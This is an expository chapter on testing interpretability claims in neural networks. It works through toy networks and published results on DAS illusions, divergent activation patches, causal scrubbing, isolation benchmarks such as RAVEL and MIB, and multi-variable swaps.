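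A claim such as "this direction holds the variable" is about what the network does on ordinary inputs. Training adjusts the network only on states that inputs produce. In any other state, the signal may travel through parts that are inactive on every input, and the output can then match the algorithm's prediction for reasons unrelated to how the network normally reaches its answer.

### A full effect through a silent neuron

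Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the problem with a network that copies a number $x$ to its output. It has three hidden neurons:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad \text{output} = 2h_2 + h_3 = x$$

Neurons 1 and 3 both hold the number, but neuron 1 has no effect on the output. Neuron 2 has a large weight on the output but is zero for every input.

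Now swap along the direction (1, 1, 0), which involves only the first two neurons. If the source input is $x'$, the new state and output are

$$h' = \left(\frac{x+x'}{2},\ \frac{x'-x}{2},\ x\right), \qquad 2\cdot\frac{x'-x}{2} + x = x'$$

The output is exactly the source's, although neuron 3 still holds the base's number. With $x = 1$ and $x' = 5$, the possible swaps compare as follows:

| What the swap replaces | Hidden state | Output |
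|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The whole state | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Neuron 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Neuron 1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neuron 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neurons 1 and 2 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Direction (1, 1, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Direction (1, −1, 0) | (3, −2, 1) | −3 |

The swap along (1, 1, 0) takes the difference of 4 in neuron 1 and adds half of it, 2, to each of the two neurons. The 2 added to neuron 1 has no effect, but the 2 added to neuron 2 is doubled, which gives an effect of 4. Swapping both neurons completely has no effect, because the swaps along (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0) have effects of 4 and −4, which cancel out. Checking the length of the swapped state (3, 2, 1) would not expose the problem either, because it is 3.7, between the base's 1.4 and the source's 7.1.

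The general recipe needs two directions at right angles. A disconnected direction varies with the input, but nothing later in the network depends on it. A dormant direction can change the output, but it has nearly the same value on every input. A swap along either one alone does little or nothing. If we combine them at an angle $\alpha$,

$$v = \cos\alpha\; v_{\text{disconnected}} + \sin\alpha\; v_{\text{dormant}}$$

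then a swap along $v$ moves the state along the dormant direction by $\cos\alpha\sin\alpha$ times the difference between the two inputs along the disconnected one. This factor is largest at 45 degrees, where it is one half. The spurious alignments that Sutter and colleagues built with invertible linear maps join two directions in a similar way.

### An MLP layer outside the circuit

In GPT-2 Small, an MLP layer has 3,072 hidden neurons but writes to a residual stream of only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activations, three quarters of the total, don't affect its output. Suppose an early component sends a variable to a later one through the residual stream, and an MLP between them plays no part. The variable can usually still be read from the MLP's neurons, including from the dimensions that don't affect its output. The MLP's weights could also write the variable's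 direction into the stream, although they normally don't. Makelov and colleagues therefore expect almost every such MLP to contain a direction that appears to carry the variable.

The test task was to complete sentences like the one about Mary and John. Heads in layers 7 and 8 write the position of the repeated name into the residual stream, and heads in layers 9 to 11 use it to find the other name. Earlier work had found no significant contribution from the MLP in layer 8, which is between the two groups.

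The researchers trained one-dimensional DAS on that MLP's neurons and, separately, on the residual stream after layer 8. They tested both directions on new names, objects, places and sentence templates. The base and source differed only in the order of the first two names, so a successful swap should make the model predict the repeated name. The table shows the percentage by which each swap reduced the log odds of the correct name over the repeated one. At 100%, the average log odds are zero, so neither name is favored on average.

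| What the swap replaces | Preference removed | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons of the MLP | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The part of it that the output weights use | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The part of it that they ignore | 0% | 0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The part of it that the later heads use | 127.5% | 63.1% |
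| The part of it that they ignore | 13.9% | 0.4% |

Swapping the whole MLP slightly strengthened the correct answer, while swapping one direction inside it removed nearly half the preference for that answer. The two parts of that direction have lengths of about 0.75 and 0.65, close to the equal mixture in the recipe, and swapping either part alone has little effect. The ignored part distinguishes the two name orders much more clearly than the used part does. The swap made the MLP's output depend strongly on the name order along the direction that the later heads respond to, where it had barely depended on it before.

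The residual-stream direction passes the same checks. Swapping along it also has a larger effect than swapping the whole state, as is often true of learned directions, but removing the part that does not affect the later heads reduces its effect only slightly. Its cosine similarity with the direction to which those heads are most sensitive is 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

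In the conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) also trained DAS on a randomly weighted imitation of the layer-8 MLP and added the change from each swap to the real MLP's output. The learned direction removed more of the preference than the original direction had. The effect therefore requires an MLP in the right place, but that MLP need not have learned anything about names.

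The second experiment tested factual recall in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers took 40 pairs of facts covering eight relations and trained a separate direction for each pair in various MLP layers. Swapping activations along such a direction could make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The effect disappeared when they swapped only the part of the direction that the output weights use, and swapping the whole MLP had almost no effect. The difference between the two facts' hidden states had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the part of the direction that the output weights ignore and 0.4 with the part they use.

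The fact experiment also helps explain why a model-editing technique called ROME works even in layers that do not seem to store the edited fact, as other researchers had found. ROME changes a fact by making a small adjustment to one MLP's output weights. Makelov and colleagues proved that every one-dimensional fact swap in an MLP has an equivalent weight edit at the token where the swap takes place. Conversely, they closely imitated ROME's edits in layers 20 to 35 by changing the state along one direction. Without the part of that direction that the output weights ignore, the imitations scored below 0.001 on a scale where 1 is complete success. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the edited layer stored the fact.

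### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Makelov and colleagues call the MLP direction an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). Several of them had developed DAS, and Atticus Geiger is also an author of the conference version of the paper they criticise.

Wu and colleagues mainly argue that a good direction can fail the test for an illusion. The test removes the part of a direction that later weights ignore and checks whether the effect survives. In the three-neuron network, everyone regards neuron 3 as the correct unit. The output depends on the state only along (0, 2, 1), so neuron 3's direction (0, 0, 1) splits into a used part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), and an ignored part, (0, −0.4, 0.8). When Wu and colleagues put only the used part into the swap formula, the output rises from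 1 to 1.8 instead of 5. Neuron 3 keeps only 20% of its effect, so it would count as an illusion.

This result depends on leaving the used part at its reduced length of 0.45. Makelov and colleagues swap along the line that the used part spans, which means rescaling that part to length 1, and the output then reaches 5. Rescaling therefore removes the shortfall, contrary to a footnote in the reply, which states that it would make the shortfall larger.

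The rescaled test does not pick out the right unit in the toy network, because the direction (1, 1, 0) also passes with its full effect. The output depends on only one direction, so the part of every swap that affects the output lies along the same line. Without rescaling, (1, 1, 0) keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as neuron 3, so that version does not pick out the right unit either. The rescaled test is more informative in GPT-2's MLP, where the output weights use 768 dimensions and the used part of a direction can fail.

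Wu and colleagues' broader point does not depend on this calculation. Hidden states vary across inputs in many dimensions, and later layers need not use all of them. A direction that follows this variation will therefore usually have a component that later layers ignore. Wu and colleagues agree that MLPs like the one in layer 8 will often contain such directions, but they regard this as a fact about the geometry of the network's states.

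Both sides also accept that the toy network does not determine which direction is the real one. We can describe its state using the perpendicular directions (1, 1, 0), (−1, 1, −2) and (−1, 1, 1). The first carries the number to the output, the second varies but does not affect the output, and the third is always zero but could affect it if changed. In these coordinates, (1, 1, 0) looks like the correct unit.

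Makelov and colleagues reply that in GPT-2, a similar change of coordinates would have to mix the MLP's neurons with the outputs of other components. They therefore assume that heads and MLPs are meaningful units. They acknowledge that the MLP could instead contain two parts that both carry the name order and cancel each other out. They consider this unlikely because the effect appears even with random weights, and because the same near-perfect cancellation would have to occur in many layers.

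The rest of Wu and colleagues' reply concerns the experiments. The MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of predictions in a model that solves about 91.6% of the examples, and they interpret this as a failure to find anything. They add that the log-odds measure can be misleading. For example, if a model gives the correct name a probability of 50.5% and the swap lowers it to 50.25%, the swap has removed about half of the preference without changing the answer.

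That example is far from the actual case. GPT-2's average preference in the original paper was about 3.5 in log odds, or 33 to 1, and removing 46.7% of it leaves roughly 6.5 to 1. Several components contribute to this task, so a single component with this large an effect would look important. In effect, the two groups disagree about what counts as a positive result. A researcher who required a high IIA would have dismissed the MLP direction, while one who ranked components by their effect on the log odds would have mistakenly added the MLP to the circuit.

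Wu and colleagues' own DAS runs showed the same pattern in where the name order is represented. IIA was about 70% for the residual stream after layer 8, 48% for that layer's attention output and 4% for its MLP neurons.

Their criticism of the fact experiment is stronger. The researchers trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. Such a test can support only the algorithm "return the source's answer", and many directions could fit it by chance. The conference version itself says the results suggest that the effect is strongest when DAS overfits to a small dataset. The experiment therefore shows what DAS can do with one pair, but it provides little evidence about a direction fitted to many facts and tested on new ones. The name experiment avoids this objection because its test sentences were new.

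The reply does not overturn Makelov and colleagues' central finding that a swap can have a substantial effect in a layer that does not normally pass on the variable. It shows that a direction should not be rejected just because it relies on an ignored part. The stronger evidence against the MLP direction comes from swapping the whole layer and from the test on random weights.

### How often swaps leave the natural states

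Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, asked how general the problem is. They call a state divergent if it falls outside the set of states that inputs produce. Suppose that set is a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin. Combining the first coordinate of the state (1, 0) with the second coordinate of the state (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it is 1.41 from the centre.

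They prove that swaps of single coordinates always stay inside the set only if every value of each coordinate can occur with every combination of values of the others. A convex set meets this condition only if it is a box aligned with the axes. For a rotated unit, the box must be aligned with the rotated axes. The equality network meets the corresponding condition for whole cells because its inputs allow every combination of pairs. In language, many properties occur together, so the condition will often fail.

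The experiments covered three methods, each in one published setting:

- adding the difference between two class averages to a hidden state, in Llama-3-8B-Instruct
- replacing a hidden state with an SAE's reconstruction of it, in the same model
- swapping a Boundless DAS unit, in the Alpaca price task

Grant and colleagues measured divergence with the earth mover's distance, which is roughly the average distance the points of one set must move to turn it into the other. In all three settings, the altered states were further from natural states than two sets of natural states were from each other. They stress that this does not make the methods or the conclusions drawn from them wrong. Three settings are too few to estimate how large the divergence usually is.

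### Harmless and harmful divergence

Some divergence has no consequences. In the toy network, swapping neuron 3 gives (1, 0, 5), which no input produces, but the only mismatch is in neuron 1, which does not affect the output. Grant and colleagues call divergence harmless to many claims when it does not change how later computations respond. In another of their cases, later layers use only the sign of a number that tends to rise and fall with a second number. A swap can then pair a small positive value of the first with a large value of the second. This pair may never occur naturally, but the output does not change.

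Divergence can be harmful when it activates what they call a hidden pathway, meaning a part of the network that is inactive on natural states but affects the output after an intervention. Their example is a small classifier with four inputs and three ReLU neurons:

$$u_1 = \text{ReLU}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)$$

$$u_2 = \text{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5), \qquad u_3 = \text{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

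The network chooses class A if the sum of the three is positive. Each class has two natural states. The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding it to a class B state should turn it into class A.

| State | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
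| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B state, shifted: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B state, shifted: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Both shifted states give the intended answer, but the first does so only through $u_3$, which is zero on every natural state. Moving that state to the nearest mixture of natural A states gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where all three neurons are zero, so the network no longer chooses A. The corrected state is closer to the natural states but is still not one of them.

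A hidden pathway can also have effects that a test misses. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third class, C, and a number supplied by the context. The first shifted state still gives A when that number is below 0.75, but gives C when it is above. Natural states give C only when the number exceeds 1.25. If every test used a context below 0.75, the intervention would look perfectly successful.

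Whether divergence is harmful depends on the claim being made. In the toy network, the natural state for $x = 5$ is (5, 0, 5). Swapping neuron 3 gives a state that differs from this by (−4, 0, 0), and swapping along (1, 1, 0) gives one that differs by (−2, 2, −4). Neither difference changes the output, because neuron 1 does not affect it and the changes in neurons 2 and 3 cancel (2 × 2 − 4 = 0). Both swaps therefore support the claim that changing the state in this way gives the source's output. Only the second could suggest, wrongly, that neuron 2 normally helps to carry the number.

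Grant and colleagues also propose an approximate automatic check. It finds the part of a swapped state that lies outside the nearby natural states, adds that part to other natural states, and classifies it as harmful if the output changes. In the toy network, this check would flag both swaps, including the correct one.

### Keeping swapped states realistic

Another approach is to train the unit so that its swaps produce realistic states. Grant and colleagues use a counterfactual latent loss, from Grant's earlier *Model Alignment Search*. For each swap, they collect natural states in which every variable has the value it should have after the swap, and average them to get a target $h_{\text{CL}}$. The loss is

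$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}} = \tfrac12\,\|h' - h_{\text{CL}}\|^2 - \tfrac12\cos(h', h_{\text{CL}})$$

and they add it to the usual DAS loss with an adjustable weight. In the Alpaca task, small weights reduced the divergence without lowering IIA.

They also tested a version of the loss that applies only to the dimensions aligned with a variable and can replace the DAS loss entirely. The test used artificial hidden states with two meaningful dimensions, 16 dimensions of noise and ten classes. The new loss reduced the earth mover's distance along the meaningful dimensions to 0.007, from 0.032 with ordinary DAS, and IIA was 99.9%, compared with 99.7% for DAS. The units it found also transferred better to a group of classes with different spacing. Across 30 training runs, the divergence during training accounted for 73% of the variation in IIA on the new classes.

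These gains come mostly from small synthetic problems, and Grant and colleagues note that hidden pathways may still be active even when divergence is lower. The method also needs natural examples of each combination of values. The existing data for the Alpaca task contained few such examples, so the researchers had to generate them.

In the toy network, minimizing the loss would favor the direction (1, 0, 1) over both neuron 3 and (1, 1, 0), because swapping along it turns the hidden state (1, 0, 1) into exactly the target, (5, 0, 5). This direction avoids the silent neuron but includes neuron 1, which does not affect the output. A realistic swap can therefore follow the natural variation in hidden states without showing which part of that variation the network uses.

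*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) takes a related approach, dividing the hidden state into subspaces that carry as little information about one another as possible. A split like the one around (1, 1, 0) would score badly because each part carries information about the other. When subspaces share little information, values from different inputs should combine more freely, which the paper gives as a reason to trust its own swaps.

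Bao and colleagues, who introduced CDAS in 2026, argue that training a swap to maximise the probability of an answer encourages overfitting. *Whose Effect Is It?* describes CDAS as keeping the DAS swap but training it to match the source run's whole distribution over next tokens. The loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they are identical. Training therefore no longer rewards pushing an answer beyond its probability in the source run.

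A hidden state can produce the matching output and still be unrealistic. In the toy network, the swap along (1, 1, 0) reproduces the source's output exactly, so a loss on the output alone would not penalize it. The source's output distribution is also the wrong target when the algorithm predicts an answer that neither run gives, as in the equality network.

Some questions can only be answered by using unnatural states. In every natural state of the toy network, neurons 1 and 3 hold the same number, so the output could depend on either. Only unnatural states such as (1, 0, 5) and (5, 0, 1) show that the output depends on neuron 3.

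Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, study this limit for pairs of components. Suppose component A outputs $a$, and component B normally copies it, so $b = a$. Both are zero on the base input. One hypothesis is that the final result equals $b$, and another is that it equals $b + a(b - a)$. Both predict 1 whether we set A to 1 and let B follow or set only B to 1. If we set A to 1 and hold B at 0, they predict 0 and −1 respectively, but patching one component at a time never produces that state.

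Kadu and colleagues found a weaker form of the same problem in 185 runs on three language models. Patching one component at a time could in principle distinguish all the hypotheses in the class they tested, but the relevant interaction was often small. In 171 runs, its mean square was more than ten times larger when they patched both components together.

Kadu and colleagues also tested the heads that handle name order in GPT-2 Small by changing an earlier head while holding a later head's output fixed. In the median run, this changed the later head's effect on the answer by only 2.62% of its typical size. They treat the result as exploratory because their comparison with control heads was inconclusive. For this pair of heads, though, an effect measured in one mixed state was a good guide to the effect in another.

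## Tests that strengthen or weaken a claim based on a partial swap

A successful swap is enough to show that a unit can control a variable. In the toy network with the silent neuron, even the direction (1, 1, 0) meets this standard, because swapping along it always produces the source's number. Someone who only wants to change a model's output needs no further evidence. Researchers usually want to claim more, for example that the network stores the variable in this unit and nowhere else. That claim can be false even if every swap succeeds, so it needs a separate test.

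### Looking for a second copy

Suppose a network stores a number $x$ twice and outputs the average of the two copies:

$$h = (x,\ x), \qquad \text{output} = \tfrac12(h_1 + h_2)$$

With 2 as the base and 10 as the source, there are four possible runs:

| What the swap replaces | Hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (2, 2) | 2 |
| First copy | (10, 2) | 6 |
| Second copy | (2, 10) | 6 |
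| Both | (10, 10) | 10 |

Swapping the first copy moves the output only halfway. This result alone is ambiguous, because swapping a badly fitted direction could also have half the effect. The third row shows that the first neuron does not hold the variable alone, because swapping the remainder moves the output to 6 instead of leaving it at 2.

*Whose Effect Is It?* proves that, to first order, the effects of the parts add up to the effect of the whole state. If the remainder has no effect, then the unit accounts for everything that this hidden state passes on. A positive effect suggests that part of the variable is in the remainder. A negative effect means that the unit has a larger effect than the whole state, as learned directions often do.

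Scoring the test by labels can hide a copy. Suppose $x$ is 0 or 1, $h_1$ and $h_2$ are both copies of $x$, and the network outputs True if $0.6h_1 + 0.4h_2$ is above 0.5. Swapping $h_1$ always gives the source's label, and swapping $h_2$ never changes the label. IIA therefore does not detect the copy in $h_2$, although $h_2$ supplies 40% of the sum. Measuring the change in the sum would reveal it.

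The direction of the swap can matter too. If the network outputs True whenever either copy is 1, changing one copy from 0 to 1 makes the output True, but changing one copy from 1 to 0 has no effect when the other copy is still 1. In that direction, only swapping both shows that the network depends on the two neurons.

All of this concerns one hidden state. A variable can have further copies at other tokens, so "nowhere else" requires swapping those as well.

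### Holding, resampling, averaging or removing the remainder

An interchange intervention holds the remainder at its base values. One can also keep the unit as it is and replace the remainder with its values from a random input, its average over many inputs, or zero. These three replacements are forms of ablation, and they can give different results.

Consider three networks in which neuron 1 is the unit and holds the input, which is 1, 5 or 9 with equal probability. Neuron 2 is the remainder:

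- In the first network, neuron 2 is a second copy, and the output is the average of the two neurons.
- In the second, neuron 2 is always 3, and the output is the sum.
- In the third, neuron 2 is 1 or −1 equally often, depending on some unrelated property of the input. The output is neuron 1 multiplied by the absolute value of neuron 2.

For the input 9, the outputs are:

| Treatment of neuron 2 | Second copy | Constant | Sign |
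|---|---|---|---|
| Keep its value | 9 | 12 | 9 |
| Take it from a random input | 5, 7 or 9 | 12 | 9 |
| Set it to its average | 7 | 12 | 0 |
| Set it to zero | 4.5 | 9 | 0 |

Only the first network stores the variable twice, and resampling neuron 2 is the only test that changes the output of that network alone. Setting the neuron to its average also changes the output of the third network, because the average is 0, a value the neuron never takes there. Zeroing it changes the output of all three. In the second network, zeroing removes a constant that later computations rely on but that carries no information about the input.

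Resampling has drawbacks too. If the remainder holds another variable that the task needs, as neurons 5–8 do when the unit is Y1, a random replacement will change the answer even though Y1 has no second copy. The hypothesis must therefore specify which parts are irrelevant. Random replacements can also create unrealistic states.

Mueller and colleagues compared some of these treatments in another part of the *MIB* benchmark, on finding circuits. A circuit is a set of connections between heads and MLPs that is supposed to do a task without the rest of the network. They scored each connection with a fast approximation of the effect of ablating it, built circuits of many sizes from the top-scoring connections, and measured how far the circuits' behaviour was from the full model's. The ablations took values from a counterfactual input (one that differs from the original in a chosen respect),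 from an average, or from a constant trained to do as little damage as possible. Lower is better in the first three columns. The last column is for a model trained to contain a known circuit, and there higher is better.

| Replacement used for rating | GPT-2, names | Qwen-2.5, names | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | Recovery of the known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual input | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
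| Average | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| Trained constant | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| None (random circuits) | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |

Counterfactual inputs do best in the first three columns, but Mueller and colleagues say this is expected because the final scoring also used counterfactual inputs. The other two treatments did slightly better where the true circuit is known. The comparison therefore gives no strong reason to prefer one treatment for every purpose.

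### Causal scrubbing

In 2022, researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built a general test around resampling, which they called causal scrubbing. Like an interchange intervention, it starts from an algorithm and an alignment. For each base input, it works as follows:

1. For each variable in the algorithm, draw another input at random that gives the variable the same value as the base does.
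2. Overwrite the aligned unit with its value on that input, using a separate draw for each unit.
3. Overwrite everything that is irrelevant according to the hypothesis with values from unrelated random inputs.
4. Compare the network's average performance with its performance before the replacements.

If the hypothesis is right, performance should not change. In the equality network, the base (pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square) makes Y1 True and Y2 False. Neurons 1–4 may take their values from any input whose first pair is equal, and neurons 5–8 from any input whose second pair is unequal. The network still outputs False, so the hypothesis passes. If the hypothesis wrongly listed neurons 5–8 as irrelevant, their values would come from any input. A third of the time, the second pair would then be equal and the answer would change to True.

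Interchange interventions and causal scrubbing are complementary tests. An interchange intervention changes the value of a variable in the algorithm, whereas causal scrubbing keeps the algorithm's values the same and changes only what should make no difference if the hypothesis is true. The tests therefore disagree about some hypotheses.

Scrubbing accepts any hypothesis in which every unit is claimed to matter and to store the complete input. Suppose a network holds two numbers in separate neurons and adds them. An incorrect algorithm has variables A and B, one per neuron, and each stores both numbers. Its last step takes in A and B but adds only the two numbers in A. Scrubbing may replace a neuron's value only with one from an input that gives the neuron's variable the same value. The base is the only such input, so nothing changes and the algorithm passes. An interchange intervention shows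 that the algorithm is wrong. With base (1, 2) and source (5, 7), taking A from the source makes the algorithm output 5 + 7 = 12, but taking the first neuron's value from the source makes the network output 5 + 2 = 7.

Averaging can also hide errors. If a network outputs 1 and −1 equally often, its average output is 0, and resampling everything leaves that average unchanged. A scrubbing test that compared average outputs would therefore accept the hypothesis that nothing in the network matters. IIA compares outputs one swap at a time, so these errors cannot cancel.

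Scrubbing is the stricter test in one respect, because it treats every path through the network separately. Suppose an attention head feeds two later heads, and the hypothesis is that only the first of these uses its information. An ordinary swap sets the early head once, so both later heads receive the new value. Scrubbing can give the first later head an appropriate value and the second a random one, which can expose an error that no ordinary swap would reveal. But the number of paths, and therefore the computation required, can grow exponentially with the size of the hypothesis.

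### Isolation and the RAVEL benchmark

A unit can also encode more than the intended attribute, so a swap meant to change a city's continent also changes its language. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measures this with a dataset of cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with four to six attributes.

Suppose the unit is supposed to hold the continent and the source is "Tokyo is a large city". After the swap, a model that reads "Paris is in the continent of" should continue with "Asia". When it reads "People in Paris speak", it should still continue with "French". The share of successes of the first kind is the Cause score, and the share of the second kind, averaged over the other attributes, is the Iso score (for isolation). The final score is

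$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac12(\text{Cause} + \text{Iso})$$

Huang and colleagues tested units in Llama2-7B's hidden state at the last token of each name. They also modified the training of two methods to reward isolation as well as the intended change. The table shows the best layer's score, in percent, on entities and on prompts not used for training.

| Unit | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
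| Whole hidden state | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| SAE features | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Subspace from an adversarial probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Selected dimensions | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Selected dimensions, trained for isolation | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| DAS, trained for isolation | 60.1 | 65.6 |

These scores should be compared with those of a unit that has no effect. Such a unit never disturbs another attribute, so its Iso score is 100% and its final score is at least 50%. Whole states, principal components and SAE features all scored below 50%. The SAE features may have scored low partly because of the SAE's reconstruction error, and partly because Huang and colleagues selected them using a classifier that read attributes from them instead of using swaps. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for SAEs, uses the same two scores but trains a mask to select the features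 that transfer an attribute.

Larger units generally had higher Cause scores and lower Iso scores. Swapping the continent unit found by ordinary DAS changed the city's time zone in 62% of cases, and training for isolation greatly reduced such side effects. Country remained hard to separate from language, and latitude from longitude, with all five supervised methods. That agreement makes it more likely that the model itself ties these attributes together, since a flaw in one training objective would not affect all five methods.

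Later results come from the *MIB* version of the city task, in which a unit with no effect again scores at least 50%. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* adds scores for a random subspace and for its own method, which learns a subspace from the model's probabilities for a list of possible answers and so needs no correct labels. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, tried a different kind of unit. They divided the space of hidden states into thousands of regions, each with a centre and ten directions of local variation, and then selected the centres and directions that best carried an attribute. These are the best-layer scores for Gemma-2 2B, in percent:

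| Unit | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random subspace | 62 | 51 | 55 |
| Whole hidden vector | 62 | 57 | 56 |
| SAE features | 72 | 56 | 59 |
| Selected dimensions | 71 | 65 | 58 |
| Subspace from *Programmable Semantic Interventions* | 80 | 60 | 64 |
| Regions | 86 | 60 | 64 |
| DAS | 85 | 67 | 70 |

The random subspace probably scores above 50% because some pairs of cities share an attribute, so leaving the answer unchanged is correct. Relative to this baseline, the SAE features gain only 4 or 5 points on country and language, while DAS gains about 15. On continent, the regions score about a point higher than DAS, but this difference means little because Shafran and colleagues took the other methods' scores from the original benchmark paper and measured their own on its validation data. Using only the centres of the regions worked almost as well for all three attributes,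 but it reduced accuracy from 80% to 39% for the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question, so that variable depends on variation within regions.

Multiple choice allows another isolation test, because a unit that should hold the answer's position might also carry its letter. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* examines 44 pairs in which transferring the position and transferring the letter would produce different outputs. After a DAS swap, Gemma-2 2B output the base's letter at the source's position 77% of the time and the source's letter 5% of the time. With no swap, it output the source's letter 7% of the time, so the unit does not seem to carry the letter. After a whole-state swap, the figures were 45% for the base's letter at the source's position and 14% for the source's letter.

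### Swapping several variables together

An algorithm with several variables can pass every test that swaps one of them and still be wrong. Suppose a network has five identical units. Each is True if the input number is from 5 to 10, and the network outputs what the majority of them hold. The proposed algorithm also has five variables, but they differ:

- Variables 1 and 2 are True if the number is at least 5.
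- Variables 3 and 4 are True if the number is at most 10.
- Variable 5 is True if both conditions hold.

The algorithm outputs True if at least four of its variables are True. The network and the algorithm both answer every input correctly. Swapping one unit in the network doesn't change its answer, because the other four outweigh it. Swapping one variable in the algorithm doesn't change its answer either, because at least four variables are still True for a base between 5 and 10, and at most three are True for any other base. The network therefore matches the wrong algorithm on every swap of a single unit.

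Swapping two variables exposes the difference. Let the base be 7 and the source 1:

| Run | Values of 1 to 5 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Network, base | True, True, True, True, True | True |
| Network, units 1 and 2 from the source | False, False, True, True, True | True |
| Algorithm, base | True, True, True, True, True | True |
| Algorithm, variables 1 and 2 from the source | False, False, True, True, True | False |

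Early interchange interventions swapped one variable at a time, and later versions allow joint swaps. Five variables can be swapped in 31 combinations, and $n$ variables in $2^n - 1$, not counting the choice of sources. For an algorithm with many variables, researchers have to sample the combinations.

### Steps the network does not perform

IIA compares only outputs. If the algorithm has one intermediate variable, an IIA of 100% on all pairs still implies an abstraction. With more variables, IIA can be 100% even if the algorithm contains steps that the network never carries out.

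We can add such a step to the algorithm for the equality network. The step computes W, which is True if the third object is a square, and no other step uses W. We align W with the four neurons in the second hidden layer that are always zero. Swapping these neurons replaces zeros with zeros, and swapping W never changes the algorithm's answer, so the network and the algorithm agree after every swap. But the four neurons cannot represent W, because the same four zeros would have to mean both True and False.

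A milder version of this problem occurs in practice. In the task with Mary and John, one of *MIB*'s variables is the identity of the repeated name, and swapping it should not change which name GPT-2 Small predicts. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* reports that doing nothing therefore has an IIA of 100%, while a random subspace reaches 99.4%. The benchmark instead uses the size of the change in log odds, the only measure that can distinguish the methods here. Accuracy is informative for the variable that records where the repeated name appears, since doing nothing scores 33% and DAS scores 79%.

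Researchers can catch invented steps by checking intermediate values, using a test called locally consistent abstraction. They train a map from each unit to its variable, then check whether running one step of the network and translating the result gives the same value as translating first and running the matching step of the algorithm. No map could pass this test for W. But if all the values come from ordinary runs, an algorithm that includes only one of two identical copies passes, since each step still gives the right value. Swapping the remainder would reveal the other copy.

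Small errors also affect local checks differently from checks of the final output. In a simulation of a double pendulum, tiny rounding errors grow quickly. An algorithm that used slightly less precise numbers than the network would be nearly right at each step, but its final output could be completely different.

### Reading an intermediate accuracy

Many alignments have an IIA well above chance but well below 100%. Such a score could mean that the unit is noisy on all inputs, or that it works perfectly on some inputs and fails on others. *Bucketing the Good Apples* describes a way to distinguish these two cases, beginning with an example where the right algorithm is known.

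The researchers trained a small GPT-2 model to evaluate the formula "(A and B) or C". Each letter stands for a comparison of two tokens in the prompt that is True about half the time. The model got 99.7% of the answers right. They then used DAS to look for a unit that holds the final answer and found a direction, at one token in layer 7, with an IIA of about 0.78.

The score makes sense if that direction holds only C. Call the other branch D, so that D is "A and B" and the answer is "D or C". Swapping the direction changes C to its source value but leaves D as it was in the base. The result differs from the source's answer only if C is False in the source and D differs between the two inputs. The probability of this is

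$$\tfrac12 \times 2 \times \tfrac14 \times \tfrac34 = \tfrac{3}{16}$$

A direction that held C perfectly and nothing else would therefore have an IIA of about 81%, compared with 53% for a direction with no effect. An observed IIA of 78% is close to what we would expect from a nearly perfect unit for the wrong variable.

The method finds this without being given the formula. It discards inputs that the model gets wrong and draws a graph with one point for each remaining input. Two points are connected if swaps between them match the algorithm in both directions. The method then searches for large groups, called buckets, in which at least 98% of the pairs are connected. The BERT study of 2020 looked for similar subsets but required perfect agreement. The method also trains a classifier to predict the bucket of new inputs, which tests whether the division holds beyond the sample.

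In the logic task, D was False in one bucket and True in the other. When D is False, the answer is C, so the unit works. When D is True, the answer is always True, so a unit for C cannot cause errors. The errors occur in swaps between the buckets, which shows that the algorithm needs a separate variable for D.

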